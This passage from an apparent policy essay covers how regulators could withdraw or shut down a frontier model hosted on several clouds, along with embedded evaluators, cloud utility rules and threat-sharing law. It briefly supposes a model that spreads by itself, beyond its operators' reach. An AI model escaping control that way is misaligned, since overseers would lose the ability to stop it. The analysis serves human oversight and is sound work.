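The Commission addresses its demand to the lab, so the demand reaches a host only through the lab. Anthropic could itself stop the service it runs in Microsoft Foundry, but it would have to ask Amazon to stop a model in Bedrock. If its contract with Amazon gave it no right to withdraw a model quickly, Anthropic could be legally responsible for a service that it couldn't turn off. The Act also defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for finished AI systems, not for the models inside them, so it is unclear whether recalling a model would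 mean deleting every copy of the weights or only ending customers' access.

The power covers only the EU market, so a model withdrawn there could keep running in the United States. Many European customers use models hosted outside the EU, and hosts would have to block them by account or location. Some customers would probably get around the block.

The Commission can't order anything until it knows that something has gone wrong. Article 55 of the Act requires labs to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes legal uncertainty about which incidents count. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and hasn't said whether it reported a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health website. Requiring the lab to report avoids the problem of records being divided among many hosts, but the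 regulator then depends on the company with the most to lose from reporting.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

The US has no federal law like the AI Act, but Amodei (2026) outlined one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026. Labs would have to publicly disclose serious incidents and assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed companies would test each model, and independent evaluators would work inside each lab. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk.

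These powers would cover a stage that the hosts' API filters can't, since a lab can use a new model for months before any customer does. Amodei would also make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day version of this wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

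David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves. He argued that tests and assessments are fixed costs that a large lab with one family of models can absorb but a company that makes many small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). In October he made a similar complaint about a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that treated any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

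He has a point about the threshold. At the chip speed and 40 percent utilisation of the earlier example, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Reaching a threshold of 10^26 would cost about $140 million, so most startups would stay below it. This supports a higher threshold that officials revise regularly, as Egan and Heim recommended for their own scheme, but it doesn't show that the duties themselves are wrong.

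Other parts of the plan are hard to explain as regulatory capture. A company that wanted rules for its own protection would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield companies that complied from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei rejecting broad overrides of state laws and any such shield from lawsuits. Still, Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and questions whether the industry should police itself. A law that Congress writes with advice from Anthropic's critics would address that concern better than voluntary promises.

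Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, criticises the plan from the other side. He supports the tests, the evaluators and the power to block models, but estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He also doubts that officials could avoid contested judgements about which models to block, because the science of assessing AI risk is too immature. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how an official might use such a power against a critic. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. That process would need written reasons before an order took effect and quick access to a court afterwards, with a short emergency exception.

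A waiting period is also hard to verify from outside the lab. A host can't see whether the lab's engineers are using the new model or the old one, so someone has to check from inside.

### Assessors inside the labs

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

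OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. At the White House on 29 September, the leading labs signed a voluntary accord that recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

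With broad enough access, assessors can ask for the lab's total compute, read test results and talk to the people who trained the model, which lets them learn things that no host could. They keep that access if the lab adds another host. They could also check whether the lab observed a waiting period or ran the safety tests it described.

METR's first results show both the value of the arrangement and its limits. In November, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic would hardly have allowed that if it controlled METR completely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because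 publishing it might help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about material they can't see.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. Examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices or close it. METR's staff can warn the public, but they have no legal power over a model, and they are at Anthropic by invitation. A lab could decline to renew the arrangement after an embarrassing report, though it would have to explain why. Amodei's proposed law would require labs to have embedded evaluators, which would remove that choice.

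Assessors also depend on what the lab knows. Anthropic doesn't receive the prompts that customers send to Claude in Bedrock, so an assessor at Anthropic can't read them either. To find out how people misuse the model there, a government would also have to impose a duty on Amazon or place an assessor inside Amazon.

Few organisations can do this work, and METR already works inside both labs. That helps it compare them, but a mistake in its methods could affect the oversight of both. The labs have to show some of their most valuable secrets to outsiders, including people who also work with a competitor.

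### The cloud as a utility

Governments have long imposed special duties on railways, telephone networks and electricity companies because so many other businesses depend on them. Ramzanali wants Congress to treat the cloud in a similar way. The three largest cloud providers' combined market share is close to that of the three largest companies in US fixed broadband (68 percent) and far above that of the three largest in commercial banking (35 percent). In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman also applied the legal tradition for networks and utilities, but to the whole AI supply chain. They suggested a public option too, in which the government would provide computing services itself.

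Ramzanali proposes neutrality rules, which would stop a provider from favouring its own products or chosen partners. Such rules could prevent Google from leaving Anthropic short of chips to help Gemini. However, a strict duty to treat customers alike might also make a provider reluctant to refuse a dangerous customer. Utilities can normally refuse service in some cases. For example, an electricity company can disconnect a house with dangerous wiring if it follows published rules. A cloud law could list the safety grounds for suspending a customer and let the customer appeal. Customers such as Windsurf would then have somewhere to complain, provided the law covered labs as well as cloud providers.

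Structural separation would bar a company from running a large cloud while competing with its customers in other parts of the AI business. This would remove the conflict of interest that makes hosts unreliable supervisors and create outside hosts where none exist. On the December 2025 estimates, separating Google's lab from its cloud would cut the share of the five largest labs' compute that has no outside host from about 52 percent to 26 percent. But Google designs its chips and models together, and a forced separation could make both worse. Separation would also take years, and the companies would probably fight it in court.

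The third element is supervision. Ramzanali would designate the cloud as a critical infrastructure sector, which would give it a more formal place in federal security planning. European financial regulators already have a stronger system. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, they can inspect technology companies that banks depend on heavily, and their November 2025 list of these companies included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. These inspections are meant to keep banks' systems working, but an AI supervisor could use similar visits to test a host's off switch and security and to check its misuse records.

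The industry replies that the cloud is not a natural monopoly like a water network. Amazon points out that companies can also run their own servers. Defenders of the partnerships add that investment by cloud companies paid for much of the labs' growth. These arguments are strongest against separation and price controls, which could discourage companies from building data centres during a shortage. They are much weaker against inspections, since a cloud company can compete for customers and still let an official check that it can shut down a model. Ramzanali's proposals include know-your-customer rules, so he evidently doesn't think neutrality requires a host to serve anyone who can pay.

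These utility rules would make hosts fairer and easier to inspect, but officials would need a separate legal power to shut down a particular model.

### Stopping one model on three clouds

Suppose a US regulator had the power that Amodei proposes and found that a hypothetical lab's new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The lab sells its model roughly as Anthropic sells Claude. Amazon and Google each run copies on their own platforms. Microsoft sells a version that the lab runs on Azure machines. The lab also has its own API, which uses chips rented from several companies, and the military has a copy on a sealed network.

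| Who must receive the order | What they must do | What could keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | Reject every request on its own API and on Azure, stop internal use, and list every place that holds the weights | Research copies and backups, if the order covers only sales |
| Amazon | Stop the model in every region, including capacity that customers have reserved, and lock the weights | Customers' modified versions, if the order doesn't mention them |
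| Google | Do the same on its platform | The same |
| Microsoft | Stop selling access, and be ready to disconnect the machines | Any copy that it holds under a separate licence |
| Companies that rent chips to the lab | Nothing if the lab obeys; disconnect the machines if it refuses | The model, if they can't identify the right machines |
| The military | Stop its own copy | That copy, unless the law covers military use |

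The lab could stop its own API and the Azure service within minutes by rejecting customers' credentials. It can't access Amazon's or Google's systems, so the regulator would do better to send those companies the order at the same time than to wait for the lab to pass it on. The order would have to identify the exact version of the model. Otherwise a host might stop too little, or cut off hospitals that use an older and safer version.

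The regulator would then have to check that everyone had obeyed. Each host's meter should show no further answers from the model, and officials could send test requests from ordinary accounts. Locking the weights is better than deleting them at this stage, because investigators may need the model and a court may later decide the order was wrong. The regulator might also allow a few named customers a short delay if a sudden stop would endanger patients, although that would be hard to justify for a model that can help someone make a virus.

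If the lab refused, the regulator would have to rely on the companies that own the machines, and they may not know which machines run the model. A law could reduce this problem by requiring each lab to keep an up-to-date, confidential register of where each of its frontier models runs, who can stop it there and whom to call at night. Regular drills would reveal wrong entries.

With an exclusive host, the regulator would have two fewer clouds to deal with, and no other companies renting chips to the lab. It would still have to deal with the lab, the remaining cloud and the military, and its orders still couldn't reach stolen weights, foreign hosts outside its jurisdiction or competitors' models with the same dangerous ability. With a good register and a legal duty on every host, the extra clouds should add hours of work rather than weeks, though even hours could matter if a model spreads by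 itself.

### May rival clouds warn each other about customers?

A customer whom Amazon bans for misuse can try Google next, so a system with many hosts works better if they share warnings. US competition law doesn't generally forbid such sharing. Courts judge most exchanges of information between competitors by their effects, and in 2014 the two federal competition agencies said that properly designed sharing about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The legal risk grows if companies exchange prices or sales figures, or agree that all of them will refuse the customer. Amazon can probably tell Google that an account is using stolen passwords, as long as Google decides for itself how to respond.

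A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of a cyberattack, and it includes an exemption from antitrust law. The liability protections run until 11 December 2026 under a temporary extension, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them to 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Even if Congress does, the law would probably not cover a warning that someone has asked a model how to grow a virus, because it is about cybersecurity.

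Privacy law also limits what companies can share. Under the US Stored Communications Act, a company that stores or processes the public's data may generally give another company a customer's account records, but not the contents of messages. The Act probably covers AI services. If so, Amazon could tell Google which account had caused trouble and roughly why, but could rarely share the prompts. The Act is stricter about voluntarily disclosing account records to the government than to another company, which would make it harder for a public agency to collect the warnings. In Europe, data protection law also applies whenever a warning identifies a person.

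Banks have clearer rules for sharing information. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets them tell each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, and protects them from liability if they register with the Treasury and keep the information secure. Egan and Heim recommended that the government publish guidance on how antitrust law applies to sharing between compute providers. In September, Saunders (2026) reported in *AIPolitics 29* that Congress had already written the antitrust bill the labs wanted. The bill had not become law by December.

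If Amazon mistook a security researcher for a criminal and warned its competitors, and they automatically copied the ban, the researcher could lose access to every major model on the same day. Hosts might also be tempted to report a customer that was about to leave them for a rival. A law modelled on the banking rule could require evidence and an expiry date for each warning, and a way for the customer to correct it. It could also require every host to investigate before acting, which would slow the response to real criminals but preserve one of the main benefits of having several hosts.
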